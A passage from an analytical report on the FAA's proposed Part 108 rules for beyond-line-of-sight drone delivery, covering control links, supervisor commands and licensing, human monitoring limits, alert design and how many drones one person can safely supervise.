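The Part 108 proposal would require operators to ensure communications coverage, have procedures for handling lost contact with a drone, report lost links, and keep records of flight paths and landing places. The FAA also wants manufacturers to protect drones from deliberate electronic interference.

Mobile phone coverage maps are a poor guide to the signal a drone will get, because network antennas usually point down at the ground. A drone flying above a street where phones work well may have a weak signal, or may pick up signals from so many masts that they interfere. Operators need to measure coverage at the heights their drones will fly, including the return height.

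A second link helps most when it doesn't share equipment with the first. If each link is unavailable 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both will be unavailable at once 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each link's outages come from a shared cause, such as a power cut at a mast that serves both, they will both be unavailable about 0.1% of the time, or roughly ten times as often.

Most US drones have used unlicensed radio bands for control, including the 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz bands that Wi-Fi also uses. The FCC (2026), the US radio regulator, notes that these bands can carry high-definition video but that other users may cause interference. In April 2026 it asked for comments on whether the bands remain suitable for drones.

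DroneUp and Drone U disagree about whether to ban unlicensed radio bands for control links. DroneUp, a drone delivery company, supports allowing only licensed frequencies because users of unlicensed bands are not guaranteed protection from interference. Drone U, a training company, replies that operators have flown safely out of sight on these bands for years. Its *Part 108* (2025) proposes letting them continue if they survey local radio signals, carry redundant links and have fallback routines. DroneUp also treats the proposed ban as covering all control links for flights out of sight, while Drone U says in its detailed comments that it applies to "higher BVLOS categories".

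Drone U's safety argument depends partly on how well drones handle a lost link. Interference would mostly cause delays if drones could always land safely, but no fallback is perfect, and more interference means drones must rely on one more often. If one flight in 100 lost its link, an operator making 6,000 deliveries a day would lose supervision of 60 flights a day. A radio survey also can't account for equipment installed after it. Safe flights over remote pipelines are weak evidence of safety in suburbs where nearly every house has Wi-Fi.

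Licensed frequencies give users legal protection from interference, but a hill can still block the signal, and drones have access to relatively little licensed spectrum. In August 2024 the FCC adopted rules for control links in the band from 5,030 to 5,091 megahertz. Operators can use 20 megahertz of it for now, after coordinating with the FAA and registering with the FCC. Automated systems would later assign frequencies temporarily, with reliability that the FCC (2025) describes as suitable for controlled airspace and other safety-critical uses.

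Some commercial drones already use mobile networks, which are another licensed option. But the FCC bars airborne use of several bands, including the 800-megahertz cellular band. It has asked whether it could relax those limits without letting large numbers of fast-moving drones interfere with users on the ground. It is also considering a request from AURA Networks to open spectrum around 450 megahertz for long-range links.

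## Giving the supervisor the means to intervene

A working control link helps only if the supervisor has a command that suits the problem and enough time to use it. The FAA's Part 108 proposal would limit which commands a supervisor may have. It would also drop the requirement for a pilot's certificate, a proposed change that has divided pilots, unions and drone companies.

### What the supervisor sees and can command

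A delivery supervisor usually works indoors at a screen. The screen typically shows a map of the drones' reported positions and planned routes, along with each drone's height, speed, battery level and link strength. It may also show the weather, nearby aircraft detected through ADS-B and a camera picture of the customer's yard.

The supervisor can typically order a drone to hold, return to its hub, divert to another site or land. When told to hold, a hovering drone stays in place and a winged drone circles. Ordering a drone to land while it is over a road can be dangerous unless it can look for a clear spot by itself.

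A drone's design determines whether anyone can fly it by hand. The Chinese manufacturer DJI says that people fly most of today's drones with hand controllers, and that security and inspection crews often switch between automated and manual flight. Manual control is less useful for a delivery drone several miles away. If the camera picture and the command each take half a second to arrive, a drone flying at 26 metres per second travels 26 metres before a correction reaches it, even if the person reacts instantly.

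Under Part 135, the pilot in command has the final say over a flight. The company's manual must also name the people who may exercise *operational control*, meaning the authority to start, conduct or end flights. These people can stop the whole operation.

Stopping new launches rarely does any harm, so an operator can let anyone on duty do it. Recalling every drone at once is riskier. If 20 drones share one approach path and each takes 30 seconds to land, the last one waits nearly ten minutes and may run out of battery. A "recall all" button therefore needs software that staggers the returns and sends some drones to other sites.

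### What Part 108 would change

Part 108 would divide the pilot's responsibilities between two new positions, neither of which would require a pilot's certificate. The *operations supervisor* would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training. The *flight coordinator* would oversee flights and intervene when necessary, as supervisors do today.

DroneXL (2025), in a guide that quotes the proposal at length, reports that the operations supervisor would be the "final authority" on the safe operation of all the company's drones. FAA rules already use almost the same words for the pilot in command of a single aircraft. The company would decide whether operations supervisors had enough training, experience or expertise to qualify. Flight coordinators would need at least five hours' supervised experience with the model of drone in the previous 12 months.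 Neither would need an FAA medical certificate.

According to DroneXL, a company would need a flight coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions called for one. If the FAA accepted instructions that didn't, a drone could fly with nobody watching it. The FAA's fact sheet lists the position as a requirement for certificate holders and doesn't mention this exception. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts found the draft inconsistent about how much oversight automated flights need.

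The proposal would also require *simplified user interaction*, in which a flight coordinator gives the drone high-level commands instead of steering it. It would rule out sticks, pedals, throttles and the joystick controllers that hobbyists use, but allow buttons, knobs and touchscreens for "simple commands such as changes in air speed, altitude, and heading". A coordinator could order a climb to 300 feet or a turn to the east, but couldn't control the drone's tilt. DJI objects that the requirement would exclude even its Dock system, which automates much of the flight but keeps a pilot in control.

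### The dispute over licences and manual control

The FAA argues that drone companies already rely on technology to keep flights safe, partly because a drone has nobody on board to take over. It expects the pilot's role to keep shrinking as automation improves, so it wants to make companies, rather than individual pilots, responsible for safety and for the competence of their staff. In its view, a pilot's certificate doesn't fit a job where software does most of the flying. The FAA also points out that the Part 107 certificate requires a knowledge test but no test of flying skill.

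Critics reply that the supervisor still has some of a pilot's duties. *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight” Commercial Drones* (2025), by the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of 39 unions, lists avoiding other aircraft, dealing with air traffic control and monitoring instruments. How many of these duties remain depends on the drone. If it detects and avoids aircraft by itself, the supervisor has little part in that task, but may still have to judge a storm or answer a call from a heliport.

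Critics also doubt that the technology is reliable enough to do without a human backup. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's survey of the comments, reports that many operators saw manual control as a safety backstop. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop with 47 experts, warns that a neural network may stay within its limits in training but break them in unfamiliar situations. That is a good reason to want a backup for such software, but it doesn't show that a person could react in time.

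The strongest objection concerns training. Pilot Institute, a training company, fears that some operators would teach their staff as little as possible. Its comment to the FAA, summarised by DroneXL (2025), compares flight coordinators with airline dispatchers, who need a certificate and 200 hours of training. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former dispatcher, makes a similar comparison and objects that the proposal requires staff to be "familiar" with airspace restrictions but sets no standard for proving it.

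Some of these critics have a financial interest. Pilot Institute sells pilot training, and the proposal would shut out DJI's drones. Criticism from the delivery company DroneUp carries more weight, because stricter training would probably raise its own costs. DroneUp opposes removing the remote pilot role and finds the title "flight coordinator" ambiguous. At a minimum, it wants the job to be called "Remote Operational Control Specialist" and the training to match what the FAA requires for air-ambulance control centres.

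The main alternatives differ in what they would test:

| Proposal | Certificate or test | Practical experience or training |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | None | 5 hours with the model |
| Pilot Institute's coalition, for manual flights | Part 107 certificate plus a BVLOS rating, with a written test of 40–60 questions | 10 hours with each model |
| Duquette | FAA certificate of competency, with an exam | Standard training, renewed every 12 months |
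| DroneUp | Keep the remote pilot role | Training like that of air-ambulance control staff |
| Transportation Trades Department | Certification equivalent to a commercial pilot's | Closer to the 25 hours that it says other commercial operations require, plus regular checks |

For automated flights, Pilot Institute proposes that coordinators hold a Part 107 certificate with a separate rating and pass a written exam.

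DroneXL's *The FAA Forgot About You in Part 108* (2025) describes a coalition's proposal to keep most of the FAA's plan but add a category for flights that a pilot controls by hand or sends along a simple preset route. Each drone would have its own pilot, and operators could keep their existing drones. A pilot could fly up to half a mile away without an observer, and up to two miles with an observer or a ground-based system that detects other aircraft. Longer flights would be allowed within the tested range of such a system. The proposal also covers crop-spraying below 50 feet and flights close to structures.

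This would suit someone inspecting a bridge, who needs to steer around it and may already have the right drone. It would help package delivery much less, because one pilot per drone would keep labour costs high.

### Testing both sides on actual failures

Pilot Institute objects that simplified controls would prevent a person from taking over manually. Its best example is the loss of satellite navigation.

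Suppose a drone is hovering at 200 feet, three miles from its hub, when it loses its satellite signal in a wind of 5 metres per second. It can still stay level, measure its height by barometer and find its heading with a compass. But "hold" no longer works unless the drone has another way to detect drift. A coordinator could use heading and altitude commands to send it roughly towards open ground, but the wind could push it several metres off course every second as it descended.

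Someone with a joystick and live video could correct the drift and aim for a gap between trees. Even with a one-second delay, this would be better than just giving the drone a heading. But they would need a working link and camera, and practice at flying that model by video. A jammer might block the link as well as the satellite signals.

With a downward-facing camera, software could measure the drift even without a link to the supervisor. The example is therefore a strong argument for having a backup to satellite navigation, but a weaker one for using a joystick as the backup. Manual control would be more valuable on an existing drone that has no automatic alternative.

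Other failures call for different abilities. A pilot's licence and a joystick will not help if a motor fails at 23 feet. In the second Tolleson collision, someone needed to suspend launches, which requires a clear rule and a button rather than flying skill.

Certified knowledge would be more useful if a grass fire broke out beside a delivery route. The coordinator would have to check whether the authorities had closed the airspace, find out where helicopters were flying and decide which drones to recall. A written exam could ensure that even staff at a careless company knew where to find this information, but it wouldn't show whether they could do all this in a minute while answering other alerts.

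Well-designed controls can sometimes make up for a lack of flying experience. In a small US test of simplified controls for vertical-flight aircraft, three people who had never flown handled a flight with failures more safely and precisely than three licensed pilots. The non-pilots' controls were more automated and dealt with system failures by themselves. The groups were too small to settle the licence dispute, and because their controls differed, the test can't separate the effect of a licence from that of the design.

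### How well people monitor automation

A supervisor, licensed or not, has to notice a problem before doing anything about it. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people oversaw simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles needed human input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and participants spent almost half the time distracted.

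Distraction didn't always ruin their performance. The second-best participant was distracted for almost a third of the session but, by checking the screen at regular intervals, scored only 1% below the best. This suggests that a supervisor doesn't need to watch the screen constantly, as long as problems develop slowly enough to wait for the next check or an alert flags them.

People are also bad at watching continuously for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved in small steps and report occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

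Pilot Institute objects that Part 108 would allow a 14-hour duty day without limiting the time spent overseeing flights, whereas Part 135 limits a single pilot to eight hours of flying. The experiments support limiting how long someone watches continuously, but they don't show that eight hours is safe, since performance can fall within the first hour.

Automation that usually works can make people less watchful. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while automation monitored the gauges. Participants had to catch any faults the automation missed. They caught 82% when the automation's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed the same. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the faults. A supervisor may therefore be a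 poor backup for the software that seems most dependable, especially while doing other work.

People can also trust a recommendation over the evidence in front of them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students a computer aid for a simulated flight task. Those students responded correctly to 59% of the events that the aid failed to mention, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

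Some people also need longer than others to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

Hurrying people doesn't solve the problem. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), drivers given five seconds' warning instead of seven reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions.

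These results don't apply directly to drone delivery. Students in a laboratory have less at stake than a professional supervisor. But faults were far more frequent in these experiments than they should be on a delivery drone, and real supervisors may become even less watchful after months without a fault. A driver also knows which vehicle needs help, while a supervisor may first have to find the right drone on a map. The 17-second average for remote pilots in ASSURE's Kansas tests is probably a closer guide than the drivers' times.

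### Designing alerts that people can answer

An alert should come early enough for the supervisor to act. Butler and colleagues imagine future operators stepping in when drones approach verified safety limits. For a battery, this means warning the supervisor as soon as the software predicts that the drone won't get home without using its reserve.

Too many early warnings can teach people to ignore them. Suppose a supervisor oversees 200 flights in a shift, and one flight in 2,000 has a problem that needs human help. If the software raises a false alert on 2% of flights, the supervisor gets about four false alerts per shift and one real alert every ten shifts, so only about one alert in 41 is real.

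If false alerts were reduced to 0.2%, about one alert in five would be real. Making the software less sensitive could hide real problems, so the operator might instead require two independent sensors to agree before the software interrupts anyone. Software can also handle events with only one sensible response and record them for later review.

An alert should identify the drone, state what is wrong and show how much time is left to act. It should also show the evidence behind any recommendation, such as the camera picture next to the software's judgement that a yard is clear. This gives the supervisor a chance to catch a mistake, but it won't prevent every one, since the students in Skitka's experiment followed bad advice even when they had contrary evidence.

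Two or three choices are usually enough, because the supervisor has to read and compare them while time runs out. Less common commands can stay on another screen. The operator also has to decide in advance what the drone will do if nobody answers:

| What triggers the alert | Choices | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Software can't tell whether a yard is clear | Deliver, wait or skip | After 20 seconds, the drone skips the delivery and climbs along the path it came down |
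| A headwind will use up the battery reserve | Divert to either of two prepared sites | The drone picks the safer site while it can still reach both |
| A drone unexpectedly stops sending data | Keep launches on hold or release them | Launches on that route stay on hold |
| A storm will arrive in 20 minutes | Stop launches or recall all drones | Software stops launches, then recalls drones in time for each to land |

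The software should never treat a supervisor's silence as permission to deliver or to resume launches. But a drone in flight can't safely wait indefinitely for an answer, because its battery will run out. If there is time, an unanswered alert should go to a second person before the drone acts by itself.

### Practising for rare events

Routine flights give supervisors little practice with emergencies. At 12 minutes per delivery, the FAA's five-hour minimum covers 25 flights if the trainee watches one at a time. If one flight in 500 needs an intervention, the chance of seeing at least one during training is about 5%:

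1 − (499/500)²⁵ ≈ 0.05

With 25 hours, which covers 125 flights, the chance rises to about 22%. Most trainees would still finish without seeing an intervention.

The Transportation Trades Department objects that the FAA would let training flights count towards the five hours. It argues that training never fully replicates commercial flying and that initial experience should come from paid flights. Supervisors do need paid flights to learn the daily routine, including how to deal with interruptions and tired colleagues. But they also need training flights or simulations to practise handling a lost link or a failed sensor, which an operator shouldn't cause deliberately above a customer's house.

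The unions also want supervisors to be trained in emergency response, including how to coordinate with fire departments, and to be checked regularly, as airline pilots are. A useful check would include surprises, because a quick response to a lost link that supervisors knew was coming is poor evidence of how they would react to an unexpected one.

Supervisors could practise during their normal work, as airport security screeners do. Screening software occasionally adds a fake weapon to an X-ray picture, then notifies the screener that it was a test. A delivery company could do the same with yard checks by adding old pictures of people standing under drones. This would keep supervisors alert and measure how many people they miss. The company would have to make sure that answers to the test pictures never reached a real drone.

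### Checking whether an override is real

An operator can find out whether the supervisor could use an override in time by adding up how long each step takes:

spare time = time until harm − (report delay + noticing + understanding + acting + command delay + drone's response)

Suppose a drone's report takes half a second to arrive. The supervisor notices the alert in 3 seconds, understands it in 5 and chooses a command in 2. The command takes another half a second to arrive, and the drone needs 3 seconds to respond. The total is 14 seconds. Applying this estimate, with adjustments for what the supervisor has to do, gives very different results:

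| Situation | Time until harm | Time needed | Is the override real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone must divert within 90 seconds to keep its battery reserve | 90 s | 14 s | Yes |
| A child runs under a package that is coming down on a line | 4 s | 4.5 s, even if the supervisor is already watching | No |
| A helicopter is landing a mile ahead, and the supervisor telephones to confirm before acting | 62 s | About 2 minutes | No |
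| The same helicopter, but the supervisor holds the drone before telephoning | 62 s | 14 s | Yes |

The helicopter example shows that procedures can matter as much as the controls. The supervisor has the same "hold" button in both cases, but a rule that requires confirmation first makes the button useless. Operators should let supervisors take cautious, reversible actions before they know exactly what is wrong.

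Average response times are a poor basis for this test because they don't show how slow the slowest responses are. If supervisors need 14 seconds on average and harm occurs after 15, many will respond too late. Operators should use a time that nearly every supervisor can meet, even when busy with another drone.

Drills can provide that evidence. To show with 95% confidence that supervisors respond in time on at least 95% of occasions, an operator needs 59 independent, unannounced drills without a late or wrong response:

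0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

If supervisors fail too often in drills, the operator can alert them earlier or slow the drone down. If neither gives them enough time, the software has to handle the problem without them. The drills also have to resemble real working conditions, because a good result at nine in the morning is little evidence of how someone would perform in the thirteenth hour of a 14-hour shift.

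## Setting how many drones one person supervises

A supervisor who needs 14 seconds to rescue one drone may need several minutes if they are already dealing with another. The risk depends on the *supervision ratio*, the number of drones in flight per supervisor.

### The ratios regulators have approved

In both the United States and Australia, a pilot may fly only one drone at a time unless the regulator approves more. According to DroneXL, the FAA finished an environmental review in December 2021 that covered an increase in the number of drones per pilot in Christiansburg, Virginia. By May 2026, each Wing pilot could oversee 32 drones making paid US deliveries, according to a company presentation by Raju (2026), *Wing Drone Delivery*.

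| Operator | Drones per pilot | Date | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, paid US delivery (Part 135) | 32 | In force by May 2026 | At most six nests per pilot; no observers for its main operations |
| Wing, other US flights (Part 107) | 100 | September 2025 to September 2029 | Observers; no paid delivery out of the pilot's sight |
| Wing, Australia | 50 | In force by May 2026 | No limit on nests; no observers for its main operations |
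| Matternet, California | 20 | February 2023 | Test site only, with an observer |
| UPS Flight Forward | 1 at first | September 2023 | Pilots in Kentucky oversee flights in other states |
| Swoop Aero, Australia | 5 | May 2022 | Flights out of sight from a remote operations centre |

Wing can't use its 100-drone permission for ordinary deliveries, because the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) bars the company from carrying other people's goods for pay on flights out of the pilot's sight. Observers must also watch the sky for at least two miles around each drone. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* (2023) allowed 50 drones, but only by day and over closed or thinly populated land. In May 2025 the FAA again allowed 50, in areas that only participants could enter.

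The limit of six nests per pilot may matter as much as the limit of 32 drones. Six nests of the size Wing plans for Houston could hold 144 drones, so one pilot could supervise fewer than a quarter of them in flight at once. Running all 75 Houston sites would require at least 13 pilots on duty. With each extra nest, the pilot must monitor weather and helicopters in another area, but a single storm is less likely to affect every drone.

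One pilot may be allowed to supervise far more drones at a test site than in daily practice. Matternet first applied to fly three drones per pilot, then spent two years collecting data at its test site before the FAA allowed 20, according to its statement in DroneDJ (2023). Crosby (2023), in *Matternet 20:1 Waiver*, reported that the permission was valid only at that site and required an observer to check that the airspace was clear. Seven months later, UPS Flight Forward planned to start paid deliveries from its new control centre with one Matternet drone per pilot, according to the FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023).

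A ratio that counts only pilots can also understate the staff needed. On UPS routes that still used observers, moving the single pilot to Kentucky would have increased the number of observers from two to three without changing the number of drones per pilot.

Wing's higher ratio depends on giving its pilots few tasks. They watch many flights, the weather and other air traffic, and respond to alerts, but have no joystick or live camera picture, according to Blanks in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*. Ground staff go out to a drone that needs hands-on help. If each delivery took 12 minutes and required a 15-second check of a picture of the yard, a pilot supervising 32 drones would spend 40 minutes of every hour checking pictures.

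### Why fan-out overstates capacity

*Fan-out* is a common estimate of how many drones one person can handle:

fan-out = time a drone runs unattended ÷ time each interaction takes

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, calculated it for simulated drones inspecting buildings. Each drone needed a new launch after charging about every 526 seconds, which took 5 seconds of the pilot's attention. In a seven-minute mission, it also lost its satellite position 0.4 times on average, which took 38 seconds to deal with, and needed a new route equally often, which took 51 seconds. Taken together, a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds:

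263 ÷ 24.8 ≈ 10.6

At 10.6 drones, the supervisor has no free time. With ten of these drones, a person would be busy 94% of the time, leaving almost no time to watch the weather, answer a call from a heliport or rest. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound because real flights would add communication delays, poor camera pictures and more serious consequences, all of which would probably make interactions longer or more frequent.

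Fan-out also leaves out the time drones spend waiting for the supervisor when alerts arrive together. It is calculated as if each alert arrived just as the supervisor finished with the last.

### How long drones wait for attention

If each drone needs two minutes of attention every two flight hours, fan-out is 120 ÷ 2, or 60 drones. With only 20 drones, the supervisor gets ten alerts an hour and spends 20 minutes handling them. If the alerts arrive at random, about one in three will come while the supervisor is dealing with another drone.

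| Drones | Time the supervisor is busy | Alerts that have to wait | Average wait for those alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 1 in 6 | 1.2 minutes |
| 20 | 33% | 1 in 3 | 1.5 minutes |
| 32 | 53% | About 1 in 2 | 2.1 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 5 in 6 | 6 minutes |
| 60 | 100% | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

These waits are calculated as if every alert takes exactly two minutes. If some take 30 seconds and others ten minutes, the waits will be longer. Even an average wait of 1.5 minutes could be too long for a drone that must divert within 90 seconds to keep its battery reserve.

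Suppose a storm affects all 20 drones at once, and the supervisor needs 40 minutes to handle them one at a time. If each drone has 20 minutes of battery left, the supervisor can handle only ten before the others run out of power. A company that judged its staffing by average workload would hardly notice the problem, because the storm adds only 40 minutes of work to an eight-hour shift, about 8%.

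An operator can estimate a safer limit by asking how many drones a person could handle in such an event:

largest number = time available ÷ (time per drone × share of drones that need a person)

If the storm is 20 minutes away and each drone needs two minutes of the supervisor's attention, one person can supervise at most ten drones. If software brings nine out of ten home without help, the limit rises to 100. But if a jammer blocks satellite signals and each drone can stay safe for only two minutes, the limit falls to ten, even with that software. The operator has to calculate the limit for every event that could affect many drones, then use the smallest. These events therefore restrict how many drones one person can safely supervise more than average workload does.

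A software fault can also make several drones fail at once. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites experience from nuclear control systems, where the main worry about simultaneous failures is a fault present in every copy of a program. Amazon's two crashes in December 2024 showed that delivery fleets have the same weakness.

The FAA's 100-drone waiver requires that a failure in one drone not interfere with any other. This helps against failures that spread, such as one drone blocking another's route, but does little about a bad update, which puts the same fault in every drone from the start. An operator can reduce that risk by loading new software onto a few drones first and dividing those drones among several supervisors.

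Butler and colleagues give the example of a fleet of delivery drones coordinating through a thunderstorm while the AI on each makes its own decisions. They conclude that there are not yet methods that work at scale for proving in advance that the fleet's combined behaviour is safe. Operators therefore have to rely on simulation, drills and limits on how many drones can be in the air.

Supervisors with more drones also face more ordinary failures. Someone who oversees 32 drones for eight hours a day covers 256 flight hours daily. If a drone loses control once in 10,000 flight hours, that supervisor will face a loss of control about every 39 working days, compared with every 1,250 working days for someone who oversees one drone.

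### What experiments have found

Xu and colleagues tested their estimate on six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed. Each pilot wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a miniature three-dimensional city and supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes at a time. They had to keep the drones safe while inspecting as many points on the buildings as possible. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

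| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The pilots maintained a fairly good understanding of the overall mission but lost track of individual drones, mostly as the number rose from five to ten, which was still below the fan-out limit of 10.6. Total output kept rising, so a company that measured only output would have seen no reason to stop adding drones.

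With five drones, the pilots often rerouted individual aircraft to finish the job sooner, but with 15 they mostly left the software alone and responded to alerts. One licensed pilot said that in the real world five would be comfortable and ten would be "pushing it", and that they would fly 15 only in a simulator.

Earlier research found much lower limits when operators had more to do. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which operators with extensive control tasks worked well with two drones, but even experienced operators struggled with three in complex settings.

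In military swarms, one person supervises far more robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied field exercises in which one commander directed about 100 ground and flying robots. The commander gave the robots group tasks instead of steering each one. Estimates of the commander's workload from body sensors repeatedly passed the threshold for overload.

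None of these numbers transfers directly to delivery. The inspection drones needed attention every four or five minutes, far more often than a delivery drone should, which is a good reason to think a delivery supervisor could handle more than ten. But the inspection missions lasted only seven minutes, too short to test how supervisors perform after hours of boredom, and the averages are uncertain because there were only six participants. Delivery companies also can't accept a few crashes in a suburb the way a military commander can accept losing a few robots on a training ground.

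People can feel in control of a fleet while losing track of individual drones, and this is the finding most likely to apply to delivery. A supervisor might know that deliveries are running on time but not that two drones have stopped over the same street.

### Ways to reduce the load

The simplest way to handle an approaching storm is to stop launching drones. If every flight takes 12 minutes and the storm is 20 minutes away, all the drones will have landed before it arrives, and the supervisor won't have to command any of them individually. A company could also lower the number of drones per supervisor in advance, allowing, for example, 32 on a calm morning and ten on an afternoon when thunderstorms are likely. This would mean fewer deliveries but needs no new technology.

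It doesn't work for sudden events. If a jammer blocks satellite signals, the drones already in the air need an immediate response, and holding position is often the wrong one. In the 20-drone queue, the last drone would hold for 38 minutes before the supervisor reached it. An automatic hold therefore needs a time limit, after which the drone goes home or lands by itself, as it would after losing its link.

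Operators of drone light shows can take the more drastic step of ending every drone's flight. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) warns in *Applying for approval to conduct one-to-many RPA operations* (2024) that this may sometimes be the only safe choice. It can work over a closed field, and CASA generally expects flights with several drones per pilot to stay over ground that the operator controls. Over a suburb, the same command could bring 20 drones down on roofs and roads.

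#### Grouping drones and alerts

A single alert that a storm is affecting 20 drones is easier to handle than 20 separate alerts. Two of Xu's pilots suggested grouping drones by the building they were inspecting, so that a pilot could monitor and command each group as a unit. A delivery company could group drones by nest or remaining battery.

Grouping saves time only when the same command suits the whole group. If 17 drones can fly home against the wind and three can't, a single "return home" command would strand those three. Software would have to pick them out first and send the supervisor a separate alert. Xu and colleagues recognise this difficulty but didn't test grouping.

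The way alerts appear also matters. Barr and colleagues built software that advises one person supervising several simulated search-and-rescue drones. In an early trial, they put the drones' alerts and the software's advice in separate tabs. People felt pressured to respond to the drones and often missed important advice, so the researchers moved both into one list with different colours.

The search software also ranked its alerts by how likely it was that a drone had found a person. If the likelihood was fairly high, the drone stopped and waited for the supervisor. If it was lower, the drone kept scanning, and the supervisor could look or let the alert expire. This reduces the number of urgent interruptions, but a delivery drone should not carry on by default when its check of a yard is inconclusive. If nobody answers, it should keep its package.

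In the final trials, people who received the advice performed significantly better than those in the comparison conditions. This is encouraging for tasks with many competing choices, such as deciding which area to search next, but it is weaker evidence for delivery, where the supervisor has fewer choices and the main difficulty is noticing a rare problem.

#### Sharing drones among colleagues

Two supervisors who share 40 drones should do better than two who each watch 20, because whoever is free can take the next alert. In the earlier example, sharing would reduce the proportion of alerts that wait from one in three to about one in six. This assumes that both people understand the whole area equally well, which becomes harder as the area grows.

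NASA uses the name *m:N* for operations in which m people share N aircraft. Aubuchon and colleagues set out the agency's research plans in 2022.

Handing over a drone also takes time and creates a new risk, that each supervisor thinks the other is responsible for it. A safe handover needs a few steps:

1. The first supervisor names the drone, the problem and how much time is left.
2. The second confirms that they can see the drone and send it commands.
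3. The second accepts responsibility, and both screens show the new name.
4. Until then, the first supervisor remains responsible.

If getting a colleague's help takes 30 seconds, it makes sense for a two-minute problem but not for one that will cause harm in 20 seconds. Help is also more useful for a single difficult flight than for a storm. Four people could handle 20 drones in ten minutes, compared with 40 minutes for one person, but only if the other three don't each have 20 drones in the same storm. A company that relies on colleagues for help therefore needs some on duty who have less than a full fleet or are watching a different city.

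UPS Flight Forward's plan for Kentucky included a supervisor who could assist several pilots. If the main control software failed, the pilot would transfer the drone to a backup control station. The backup station protects against a failed screen, but the same pilot still has to look after the drone.

Xu et al. and Barr et al. each tested one person at a time, so neither measured how reliably teams hand over drones. An operator would have to measure this in its own drills, including some where two people need help at once.

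#### Better displays

Pilots in Xu's experiment relied mostly on the three-dimensional miniature and used a text list of drones to respond to alerts. They generally liked the system, but the researchers didn't compare it with an ordinary screen, so the experiment can't show whether the headset would let one person safely supervise more drones.

An early version of the design automatically zoomed in on whichever drone the pilot selected and followed it. Pilots could take control faster, but they complained that they lost sight of the rest of the mission. The final version zoomed more gently and marked the selected drone. A delivery supervisor faces the same trade-off when one drone has a weak battery and 31 others are still flying.

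### A fixed legal limit or a separate decision for each operator

The FAA's Part 108 proposal sets no general ratio of drones to supervisors. The agency would assess each plan to fly several drones at once. CASA also decides separately for each operator. It looks at crew training, screen design, the drone's automatic responses and the limits of human performance. It usually visits the operator to watch normal flights and emergency procedures, and suggests allowing at least three months for the process.

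A fixed limit would be easier to enforce. An inspector could count the drones and the people on duty, and a company under pressure to cut costs couldn't negotiate a higher number. Small companies would also know the limit before they spent money on an application. The experiments offer some support for caution, since pilots lost track of drones well before reaching their calculated capacity.

But any single number would be wrong for many operators. The approvals for Wing alone range from 32 to 100, depending on the country, the type of flight and who else is watching. A limit of ten could be too high for drones that need a person to check every yard, and too low for drones that handle nearly everything themselves. It could also discourage companies from improving their software, because a safer system would not let each person supervise more drones.

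Decisions for individual operators can turn into a general rule. The FAA's *Exemption No. 22003* (2024) let one Hylio pilot fly three large crop-spraying drones without an observer. More than 200 later petitions cited it and asked for the same permission, according to NAAA, which represents crop-spraying pilots and had raised safety concerns about Hylio's request. Delivery companies rely on precedent too. Revolution.aero's *Wing granted BVLOS authorisation by FAA* reports that the FAA granted Wing's request to fly out of sight on the basis of the exemption it had given UPS Flight Forward, but changed some of the conditions.

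Relying on precedent saves time when two operations are alike, but it is risky for supervision ratios because two companies can fly the same drone with different screens and staff, and in different weather. A ratio that is safe for a company whose software recalls the whole fleet in a storm may be dangerous for one whose supervisors must recall each drone by hand.

The case-by-case approach is therefore better for delivery, provided that regulators judge every company by the same published test. The test should include a simulated storm, a loss of satellite signals and a faulty update, each affecting every drone under one supervisor. A company could start with few drones per supervisor, which needs little evidence, and raise the number in steps as its supervisors pass the test. Each approval should state the conditions that justify it, such as the number of nests and the weather, so that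 the company has to reduce the number of drones when those conditions no longer hold.

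## Judging how far line-of-sight rules held back delivery

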